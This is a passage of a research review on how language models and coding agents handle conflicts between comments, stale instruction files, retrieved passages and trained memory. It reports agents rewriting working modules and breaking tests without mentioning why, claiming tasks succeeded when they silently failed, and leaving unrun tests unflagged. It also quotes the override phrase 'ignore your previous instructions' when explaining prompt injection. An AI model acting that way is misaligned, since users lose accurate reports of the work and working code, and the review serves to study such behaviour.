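Here *m* is the margin by which the model prefers one answer to the other. *D* marks the normal run on the destination version, *S* the normal run on the source version, and *P* the run with the replacement. Suppose the margin is −2 on the destination and 3 on the source, and one replacement raises the destination margin to 0.6. The recovery is 2.6 / 5 = 0.52, so that one list accounts for about half of the difference. A score of 0 means the replacement did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference.

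The strongest effects appeared in three places. At the changed word or number, the median of the best scores was 1.01, and the effect peaked around the second layer. At the last token before the answer, the median was 1.00, around layers 23 to 26. In between, around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median score of 0.52. In one example with Qwen2.5, the code returned `True` but the word "odd" implied `False`. Replacing the list for "odd" had the strongest effect in the early layers, replacing the list for the `0` in the code had an effect later, and replacing the list for the last token had the strongest effect in the final layers.

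The two scores near 1 are close to what the method guarantees. Replacing the changed word's list in an early layer is almost the same as swapping the word itself, and the model computes its answer from the last token's list in the final layer. The middle stage is more informative because the `0` in the code is the same in both versions when only the comment changes, so a difference in its list can come only from the comment. The comment therefore affected how the model represented the code well before the answer. This fits a model that uses the comment to interpret the code better than one that reads the two separately and picks one at the end, though it doesn't rule out the second possibility.

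The size of the middle effect should be treated with some caution because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token only if its score reached 0.3. The median of 0.52 therefore excludes all weaker tokens, and the typical run had just one token that met the threshold.

Patching has other limits. It shows that changing a list is enough to shift the answer, but not that the model needs that list, since the same information may reach the answer by other routes. It doesn't identify which components inside the layers moved the information from the comment to the code. The two versions must match token for token, which is feasible for a three-line function but hardly for a large project. Patching also can't explain why training produced a model that works this way. The researchers note that larger or closed models may behave differently.

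The same study asked the models to write tests. A test calls a function and checks the result against an expected value, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. If the model takes the expected value from a stale comment, correct code will fail the test, and a programmer or a coding agent may then change the code to match. All four models wrote fewer correct checks when comment and code disagreed. The drop was 19 to 32 points when the researchers had changed the comment or name, and 30 to 44 points when they had changed the code. Changing the code caused the larger drop in every model, and TRACE found a difference in the same direction.

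Between 18% and 42% of the checks expected the result that the comment or name implied. Up to 15% used inputs that give the same result under both interpretations, so they pass either way and don't reveal the disagreement.

### Old code left in comments

Programmers also disable lines of code by turning them into comments, often to keep an old version in case they need it again. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects and in 13% of their files. A model gets these lines along with the rest of the file.

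To measure the influence of commented-out code, the researchers took 1,000 Python files with defects found by CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of defect. They cut out the faulty lines and put them back as a comment, placed anywhere from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. Two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, then filled the gap, each using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers ran CodeQL again to check whether the original defect had returned. Only about a fifth of the defects were security vulnerabilities, and many of the others made the code harder to maintain.

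The table shows the number of defects when no comment was inserted, and the average relative increase when the comment contained the full faulty code, only its first half, or the full faulty code between tags reading "Vulnerable".

| Assistant and model | Defects without comment, per 1,000 | Full faulty code | First half only | Tagged "Vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | +23% | +10% | +15% |
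| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | +21% | +14% | +20% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | +25% | +32% | +32% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | +22% | +18% | +17% |

The largest increase was 58%, from 416 defects to 658, for Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the comment three lines below the gap. Copilot reproduced far more defects when the comment came after the gap than before it, whichever model it used. Cursor showed no such pattern, so the software around a model can affect the result as well as the model itself. Huang and colleagues suspect that Copilot gives extra weight to the text after the gap, but they had no access to its workings.

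Half of the faulty code was enough to bring back the defect, so the assistants were completing the pattern rather than only copying it. The warning tag didn't reliably prevent this, and in Cursor with GPT-4o, defects increased more with the tag than without it. Explicit instructions to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 22%.

As a further control, the researchers inserted randomly chosen commented-out code without defects, which led to fewer defects than the faulty code did, so not all commented-out code does the same damage. But unlike the random code, the faulty code also indicates what the missing lines are supposed to do. An assistant with that clue may write the same kind of operation more often, and so have more chances to make the same mistake. Inserting a corrected version of the same lines would show how much of the increase comes from the defect itself.

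### Why would a model learn to rely on comments?

Relying on the words around the code often helps a model. Huang and colleagues cite work by Heo and colleagues, who found that models write better code when the context includes comments. Lam and colleagues found that meaningful names help too. When they replaced the names in the LeetCode programs with placeholders such as `Var_1`, scores fell by 8 points on average, and by more than 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The loss was only 2 points in the artificial programs, where every function already had the uninformative name `f`. A model that ignored all comments and names to avoid being misled would therefore lose useful information.

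A plausible guess is that models learn to rely on comments because most comments in their training text are accurate. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and a docstring usually comes just before the code it describes, so a model that uses docstrings predicts the code better as long as most of them are accurate. Mismatches would be too rare to teach it much caution. Abdelsalam and colleagues note that comments and code typically agree in well-maintained projects, but they and the other researchers tested finished models and didn't examine the training text. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on code with different shares of mismatched comments, then compare how easily a false comment misleads each one.

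The experiments better support an explanation based on effort. Working out what a program does takes many steps, and a comment lets the model skip them. If models rely on comments when the work is too hard, false comments should do more harm on complicated programs and less when the model has room to work through the program. Lam and colleagues found both. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B had already done the work when it went back to the false hint, and o3-mini did worse with more effort than with less.

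## Why do coding agents follow an outdated instruction file after reading the code?

Coding agents can read the code, describe it correctly, point out that the instruction file no longer matches it, and still write what the file prescribes. A model that relies on a false comment, by contrast, often hasn't worked out what the code does.

Suppose a project's `CLAUDE.md` contains the line "Use print() for progress messages". In Python, `print` just displays text, while `logging` also records how serious each message is. The team has since moved every module to `logging` but hasn't updated the line. An agent that adds a feature now has an instruction to use `print` and existing code that uses `logging`. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) uses this example and tests what agents do in projects like it.

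Instruction files easily become outdated. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit, and a check of 356 public repositories that flagged outdated references in 23.0% of them. This happens in busy projects too. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, an instruction file in its repository still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

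### How the file and the code reach the model

Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md` into a user message directly after the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from the agent's maker. Above the file's text, it adds an introduction that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written", referring to the file's instructions. Codex also puts `AGENTS.md` into a user message, between tags that mark it as instructions, but without that introduction. In both agents, the same message can include a user-level file, which a person writes once for all their projects.

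The code reaches the agent later and separately, as the output of a file-reading tool. Models are trained to rank system and user messages above tool output, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that an agent will read. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. Agents may still use it as information, and they do act on it when no instruction covers the matter, for example by following the steps an error message suggests.

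A ranking of this kind tells the agent whose instructions to follow, but it doesn't determine which statement is true. A line of code that calls `logging` is evidence of how the project works, and there is no obvious reason for the hierarchy to count against it, but the outdated statement in `CLAUDE.md` looks like an instruction.

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and nothing in the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" is a description that anyone can check by opening a few modules. "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a rule, but whoever wrote it may only have been describing what the code did at the time. If the code later stops using print(), that description becomes false but still reads as a command.

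But the wording alone can't show which one the author meant. A team that wants to move from `print` to `logging` might write "Use logging" in the file before changing any modules. The code is then the outdated source, and the agent should follow the file. As with `find_user`, an agent that has only the text and the code often can't tell which is out of date.

### Forty projects with an outdated file

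Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, a passing set of tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or `logging`. The study covered 16 kinds of choice, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. For each choice, the project's code used one convention throughout and the instruction file prescribed the other. The code used `print` in some projects and `logging` in others, and the other kinds of choice were varied in the same way, so a model's general preference for one convention couldn't explain the results. The requests described what the feature should do without mentioning conventions.

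The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user-level file, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified each choice in the new code. A separate model, which was not told whether the sentence had been added, checked whether the final replies mentioned the conflict.

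Without the added sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the existing code. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of 80 replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md". The agent had read the modules correctly but treated them, rather than the file, as the problem. A final reply comes after the work, so it doesn't prove that the agent noticed the conflict before writing the code, but the agent did not go back and change its choices.

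On both money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices.

Codex mentioned the conflict between `AGENTS.md` and the code in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. Xu and Wu then restored and ran the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text constants, as `AGENTS.md` prescribed, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. The outdated line broke working code there, as well as making the new code inconsistent.

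The added sentence was an instruction for agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. The outdated project file stayed the same.

| Agent | Added sentence | Choices matching the code | Replies naming the conflict | Runs rewriting existing code | Runs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
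| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the sentence tells agents both to prefer the code and to report inconsistencies, and the second instruction might by itself make an agent look for them. That can't explain much of the change in Claude Code, which already mentioned the conflict in nearly every run. For Codex, the study can't separate the effect of noticing the conflict from that of being told to prefer the code.

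The sentence takes little effort to add, and it works without anyone having to find the outdated line first. But every project in the study had an outdated file and fully consistent code. If a team has just adopted a new standard and hasn't yet changed its modules, the agent would follow the old convention. A project halfway through such a change has no single existing convention to follow. Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agents put the rule in the system prompt, which would extend both the benefit and this risk to everyone. Telling the agent to list inconsistencies reduces the risk somewhat, because the team can see that the agent didn't follow the file and can object.

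### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Every run in Xu and Wu's study included an instruction file, so their results don't show how often agents would have copied the code's conventions without one. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without an instruction file.

The test project had a written standard, `STYLE.md`, and existing modules that could differ from it on ten points. These included whether timestamps should have a time zone and whether to calculate money in whole cents or in floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors because they can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. An agent received its tasks one at a time, and a program checked which option it used on each point.

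In 39 trials the standard and the code disagreed on four or ten of the points, and the agents followed the standard in every contested decision. In some of these trials the standard prescribed the better practice, so a competent model might have written the same code without it. In others the researchers swapped the two, putting the worse practice in the standard and the better one in the code. The agents wrote the worse code, including floating-point numbers for money and timestamps without a time zone.

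A further experiment compared three conditions, with ten trials of twelve tasks in each and 3,385 scored decisions in all.

| What the agent had | Decisions using the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code showing the better form | 33% |
| A standard prescribing the worse form, and code showing the better one | 0% |

The first and last rows had no exceptions in any trial. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team is better off deleting an outdated standard than leaving it in place.

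Even when no standard contradicted the existing code, agents picked up the better form from it only 33% of the time. Agents evidently don't treat the surrounding code as a strong guide to convention, so they may follow an outdated file over the code even if they don't give the file much weight.

### Is the instruction hierarchy the cause?

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the hierarchy, in which the file ranks as an instruction and the code ranks lower, as tool output. They predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence with the rank of an instruction would reverse the outcome. Both predictions were correct. The results from Codex also show that Claude Code's emphatic introduction isn't necessary for the effect.

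However, both predictions could have come true for other reasons. A model might follow the file because it treats an explicit line as the clearest statement of what the team wants. That model could still mention the conflict and keep following the file. It would also switch to the code if the user explicitly told it to, as would almost any model that obeys direct instructions.

The experiment can't distinguish these accounts because the outdated text never appeared as tool output. It was always an instruction, phrased as a command, that stated the convention outright. The code was always tool output and only showed the convention by example. Any of these differences could have caused the result.

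In the project of Mohammadi and colleagues, the standard seems to have reached the agents differently. Agents don't load `STYLE.md` automatically, and the tasks apparently included an instruction to reread it. If so, agents read it through a file-reading tool, just as they read the code, and still followed the standard over the code every time. That counts against the idea that the route alone determines which text agents follow. It doesn't rule out an explanation based on authority, because a user who sends an agent to a document gives that document some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents followed the standard because of its authority, because it was prose and not code, or because of the order in which they read the two.

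Vasilopoulos (2026) reports a similar problem in *Codified Context*. He built a 108,000-line program with Claude Code and kept 34 specification documents that agents fetched when needed. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the agent routed damage calculations in a game-like simulation through fields the project had already replaced. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. This is one developer's recollection, without a comparison run, and the main instruction file pointed agents to these documents. Still, it suggests that an outdated document can mislead an agent even when it isn't loaded as an instruction.

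Other evidence favours Xu and Wu's view that project files carry authority. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's context and recorded which one the agent followed. Across 916 runs with nine older models, rules in project files tied with those in system prompts and user requests, ahead of rules in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). Only six of the nine models showed exactly this order when analysed individually. The tests also compared instructions only with other instructions, so none set a project file against existing code. Even the rules attached to tools were in the tools' descriptions, which explain how to use them, and not in their output.

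Agents can also prefer outdated information that nobody gave them as an instruction. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules an event through a calendar tool and lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`, and the updated tool definition is in the agent's context, but the agent writes `attendees` again on the next request. The service ignores the unknown field and stores the event without participants, and the agent reports that it has scheduled the event.

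With complete documentation that showed the change in the current definition, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49% of tasks, compared with at least 88% for agents without an earlier task. The old name came only from the agent's own earlier call, so a high-ranking source can't explain why agents used it. One earlier success seems to be enough for an agent to repeat a pattern.

The same study also shows that an instruction's position can matter more than its rank. When the system prompt told agents to check the documentation before writing, only 4% did so on the final task, and success fell to 29%, from 46% without the instruction. When the same instruction was attached to the final request, every agent checked, and 99% of the tasks succeeded. If only rank mattered, the instruction would have worked at least as well in the system prompt, which is at the top of the hierarchy. Xu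 and Wu's sentence worked at the beginning of the context, but their agents had a single task in a fresh session and no earlier success to repeat.

A direct test would give agents the same outdated line as an automatically loaded instruction in half of the runs and as text in a file they open in the other half. If they followed it equally often in both cases, its rank couldn't be the main cause. Another test could replace "Use print()" with "The code uses print()" to measure how much the command form matters. Until someone runs such tests, the hierarchy is a plausible part of the explanation. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that agents give an explicit written convention far more weight than a pattern they would have to infer from code, and that an explicit instruction can reverse this.

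### Outdated lines in real projects

In the experiments on conventions, researchers wrote the conflicts themselves. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead studied three lines from real instruction files. Each line had been correct until the project changed, and had stayed in the file through later edits.

The first was a command for running some of the tests in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. It named the folder `tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The second, a procedure for adding a component to the aghub project, directed agents to a folder that had since moved. The third, in the machine-learning tool cog, gave the old location of a file.

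The researchers put small bugs into the projects and wrote 22 repair tasks. Given only the bug report as a prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, attempted each task several times with the line left outdated, corrected or deleted. The researchers recorded whether the agent used the old path in each of the 732 runs.

| Outdated line | Line left as it was | Line corrected | Line deleted |
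|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all conditions. The outdated test command caused problems while they were working on the fix, partly because its failure was hidden. The old folder no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and ended with an error. But agents had sent its output through `tail` or `head`, which shorten it. The shell, the program that runs commands, then reported that the shortening command had succeeded instead of reporting the test program's error.

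In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, at least one attempt ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those attempts as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the repair was one of these attempts. This never happened with the corrected command. The output included a message that no tests had run, unless the agent had suppressed it, as Haiku often did.

The agents usually recovered quickly. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the right place, after a median of two further tool calls. Sonnet's runs took 7.8 calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference came from an exploratory analysis and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no overall difference in effort for Haiku or for the other two lines.

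Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch, none proposed correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents' task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next session starts with the same wrong line. Users would rarely find the cause by reading the agent's messages either, because the agent cited the instruction file before first using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs.

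### Why real lines had a less uniform effect

Agents followed the instruction file in almost every constructed conflict, but their use of the real outdated lines ranged from nearly every run to none. One reason is that the constructed tasks made the conflict unavoidable. An agent that adds a progress message has to choose `print`, `logging` or something else, and Xu and Wu designed every feature to require several such choices. A real line can affect a run only if the task involves what the line describes. Every repair in pyflow ended with running the tests, so the agents needed a test command. No repair in cog required the file whose location was wrong, so the agents had no reason to look for it. The cog result therefore doesn't show that agents are good at recognising an outdated location.

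Agents followed the outdated procedure in aghub less often when the user's bug report contained the right information, but they still followed it in some runs. When the report described only the general area of the fault, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and the function's current module, Haiku went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

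The two kinds of conflict also differ in what happens after the agent complies. A program that calls `print` instead of `logging` still runs, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. A missing folder produces an error or an empty result, after which the agent can search for the right one. Mehtiyev and colleagues counted any use of the old path, even if the agent soon abandoned it, while Xu and Wu counted what remained in the finished code. Agents can therefore follow an outdated command in 78 of 80 runs and still deliver the right repair. At the first step, agents followed the test command about as readily as the conventions. Sonnet, for example, copied it whole in 35 of its 40 runs.

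The study used only three lines, each from a different project, so it can't show whether test commands are generally more dangerous than procedures or locations. It also used only one agent and two models from the same company.

Correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it in both studies that compared the two. Such a line often covers something the agent needs to know, and without it the agent has to guess. In aghub, agents whose file no longer mentioned the old folder still went there in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed it from the structure of the code. In pyflow, deleting the test command almost eliminated use of the old path, but Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the wrong command because it had to work out how to run the tests. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested conventions, agents returned to the better form in only a third of decisions after the standard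 was removed, but in all of them when given a correct standard.

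## When does a model ignore a correct source and answer from memory?

A model can also make the opposite mistake by ignoring a correct source and giving the answer it learned in training, as in the second wrong answer about `find_user`.

These context-memory conflicts are hard to study in ordinary documents because researchers usually can't tell what the model would have answered from memory. Most researchers therefore create the conflicts themselves.

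### Changing a fact in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with questions that a model answered correctly from a passage. One question was whom the US fought in the First World War, and its passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again. A model that still answers "Germany" has used its memory instead of the passage.

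They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose a model is given 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and another answer 30 times. The ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29%.

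The calculation leaves out the 30 other answers, although most of them are probably wrong. A low ratio is also ambiguous. The model may have followed the passage over an answer it had learned in training, or it may never have learned the original answer, as Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*.

Because the altered passage is false, a model that answers "Germany" contradicts its source but is right about the war. These experiments therefore measure whether a model uses the passage or its memory, not whether it made the right choice. They matter for real updates because a model that keeps its old answer here might do the same when the passage is correct and its memory is out of date. That inference is weaker when the substitute is absurd, since the model may be keeping its old answer because of the absurdity.

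Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model that they trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On the familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

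The model's training was part of the cause. When the researchers trained it on less relevant passages, it relied more on memory, presumably because those passages had often been useless. Adding altered passages to the training set cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a system trained on many passages at a time and found ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

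### Why the next study found the opposite

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that passages altered by replacing single words were easy for models to disregard. For example, when "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

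The researchers first asked each model a question without any passage and recorded its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage from scratch supporting a different answer. This removed the leftover clues, and some of the new passages were true. For example, one model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

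The same models that had kept to their remembered answers despite the word swaps mostly answered from these passages. When every passage contradicted the remembered answer, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

The models answered from memory more often when the context also contained a passage that supported the remembered answer. With one passage supporting that answer and one opposing it, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Even when two passages opposed GPT-4's answer and only one supported it, GPT-4 kept that answer about half the time. Its ratio was highest on well-known subjects, at about 80% for the most popular ones.

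A correct source may therefore be enough to override the model's memory when it is the only page returned, but it may be less likely to do so when the search also returns an old page that matches that memory. The old page is both evidence in the context and support for what the model already learned.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. They differ in the training of their models as well as the quality of their passages. Longpre and colleagues trained their model on the kind of question they tested, while Xie and colleagues used general-purpose chat models.

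### Do three situations explain the difference?

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that researchers had been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees one document, and whether it follows the document depends mostly on how coherent the document is. In the second, the document competes with the model's own answer, and the result depends mostly on how well the model learned the fact. In the third, the task determines which source to use.

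He tested five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers. For each question, he gave the models a document consisting of one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question. In a second version, the model first answered from memory, and he then told it in the next user message that a new source disagreed. For 100 questions, he also told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

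| Model | Sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns appear to leave out replies that matched neither the document nor the model's own answer. DeepSeek V3's 53.4% includes such replies, which made up about a quarter of the total.

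The instruction had by far the largest effect. Familiarity mattered too once a model had committed itself. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the well-known ones. (The preprint's discussion mistakenly attaches the higher figure to well-known facts.)

The evidence for the first situation is mixed. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the coherence of his documents, so the claim about coherence rests on other studies, which support it. Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of passage on the same models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that begin with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. Replacing that statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the passage's answer, with a median rise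 of 19 percentage points.

But several results contradict the account's implication that familiarity should matter little when the model is given only one document. Longpre and colleagues used the same word swaps throughout and got 27.1% for familiar answers and 1.5% for unfamiliar ones. In Jeripity Venkata's own test, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the lone sentence for 94.7% of the obscure subjects and 72.0% of the well-known ones. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models relied more on memory for countries that people write about often. The effect was absent in two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and the three commercial models in the table hardly show it. It may fade in models with more training.

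The experiment on the second situation has a design problem. When Jeripity Venkata only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer within a single message, the model still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. When the model had actually given the answer in an earlier turn, the rate fell to 84.0%, and he concludes that the earlier turn is necessary for the drop. However, only the two-turn version contained the words "New source disagrees", so the drop could come from the earlier answer, the warning, or both. The earlier answer is a plausible cause, since the agents in *Experience Rot* also repeated an outdated field name after using it once.

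The size of the original contradiction is also uncertain. Jeripity Venkata compares models accepting the source 96% of the time in Xie's study with models sticking to memory 47% of the time in Longpre's, but Longpre and colleagues don't report the 47% figure. Their ratios range from 1.5% to more than 50%, depending on the model and the questions.

Small changes in wording can also have effects as large as those the account tries to explain. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only how the prompt asked for the capital, for example by beginning it with "Of course", a model's reliance on memory moved by up to 95 points. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised acceptance of the statement from 29% to 93% in one older model with 2.8 billion parameters. Similar filler lowered acceptance in many newer models, by up to 39 points.

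The three situations are a useful checklist for reading an experiment: what else was in the context, whether the model had already answered, and what instructions the prompt contained. They are less reliable for predicting what a particular model will do with a particular prompt.

### The same conflict in different tasks

The effect of the task is the best-supported part of the account. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicts in five tasks.

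Researchers used questions for which published sources support more than one answer, such as what most residents of the Indian village of Kodimunai do for a living. They asked each model repeated yes-or-no questions to identify the answer it favoured. They then gave the model a passage that supported its answer, a real passage that supported the other answer, or a rewritten passage with an implausible answer. If a model favoured fishing, for example, the real passage for the other answer might say that most residents work in professions such as IT and medicine, and the rewritten one might say that they work in aerospace engineering.

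In one task, the model had to copy the sentence that answers the question. In another, it had to answer from the passage alone, and in a third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. The other two tasks required two answers. In one, the model had to report its answer from memory and the answer from a passage, and in the other, it had to report the answers from two passages.

The table gives scores for the first three tasks. The copying score measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the others measure how often the model chose the correct option out of four.

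| Model and task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, use only the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, use only memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2, use only memory | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

The model could still find and copy the relevant sentence when it contradicted the model's memory, but it did worse when it had to choose an answer. Even when Qwen2.5-14B was told to use only the passage, its score fell from 87.4 to 41.6 when the passage was implausible.

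GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost about 31 points in the same comparison. Qwen2.5-14B lost 46, although Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's loss the largest of any model. But two smaller models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, did better with the implausible contradictions than with the plausible ones.

When GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from memory, a plausible passage reduced its score from 89.2 to 33.7. The passage came from a real source and its answer was also acceptable, so a model that switches to that answer has failed to follow the instruction but hasn't necessarily become less accurate.

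GPT-5.2 struggled to use only the passage in Sun and colleagues' test, while all five of Jeripity Venkata's models managed it perfectly, probably because his task was simpler. His document was one sentence in almost the same words as the question, so using it was close to copying. Sun and colleagues required the model to interpret a passage, explain its choice and then select an option, which leaves more room for memory to influence the result. Most uses of documentation are closer to Sun and colleagues' task.

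A model can be more likely to use a source that explains why its answer is right. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the plausible passages to explain why the answer that conflicted with the model's memory was right, Qwen2.5-14B's score for using only the passage rose from 70.2 to 85.5, and its score for using only memory fell to 4.1.

The same conflict can affect a model that checks another model's answers. In one test, the supplied passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The answer under review repeated this advice and also said that home treatment was possible, which matched the answer key. GPT-4o was told to compare the answer only with the key, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A checker could similarly reject a correct update because it contradicts the checker's outdated memory.

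### Facts that change

A source is most useful for facts that have changed since the model was trained, but it may influence the model's answers least on those facts.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. It measured how far a conflicting passage shifted the probabilities a model gave to different answers. A keynote lecture summarising this work, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), reports the surprising result that passages shifted these probabilities more for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. A fact's changeability predicted a model's resistance to the passage more consistently than the popularity of the fact's subject did.

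The proposed explanation is that the model has learned conflicting answers. Training text written over ten years may name four different chief executives of the same company, and the model learns from all of it. Marjanović and colleagues found more of these conflicts for facts that can change. They also found that supplied text changed the model's answers about those facts less easily.

If this holds generally, retrieval is less reliable for facts that change, such as prices, office-holders and software versions, which are the facts people need it for. Testing a retrieval system on stable facts would then make it look better than it will be in use.

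People might expect a model with an unsettled memory to be easier to persuade, so this result is surprising, but it may be partly due to how persuasion is measured. If the model already gives the passage's answer a probability of 40%, the passage can raise it by at most 60 percentage points, whereas an answer that starts near zero can rise by almost 100. A smaller shift therefore doesn't always mean that the model rejected the passage.

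Tests with another benchmark, MULAN, gave the opposite result. Changeable facts were easier to update, according to *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), which compares MULAN with DYNAMICQA. MULAN had models complete statements after an opening such as "Imagine that the screenwriter for…", while DYNAMICQA asked questions. It is easier to imagine something than to accept it as true, so the two benchmarks may not measure quite the same behaviour.

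Jeripity Venkata found no link between resistance and the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. This doesn't settle the dispute either, because his questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry instead of to the fact in question.

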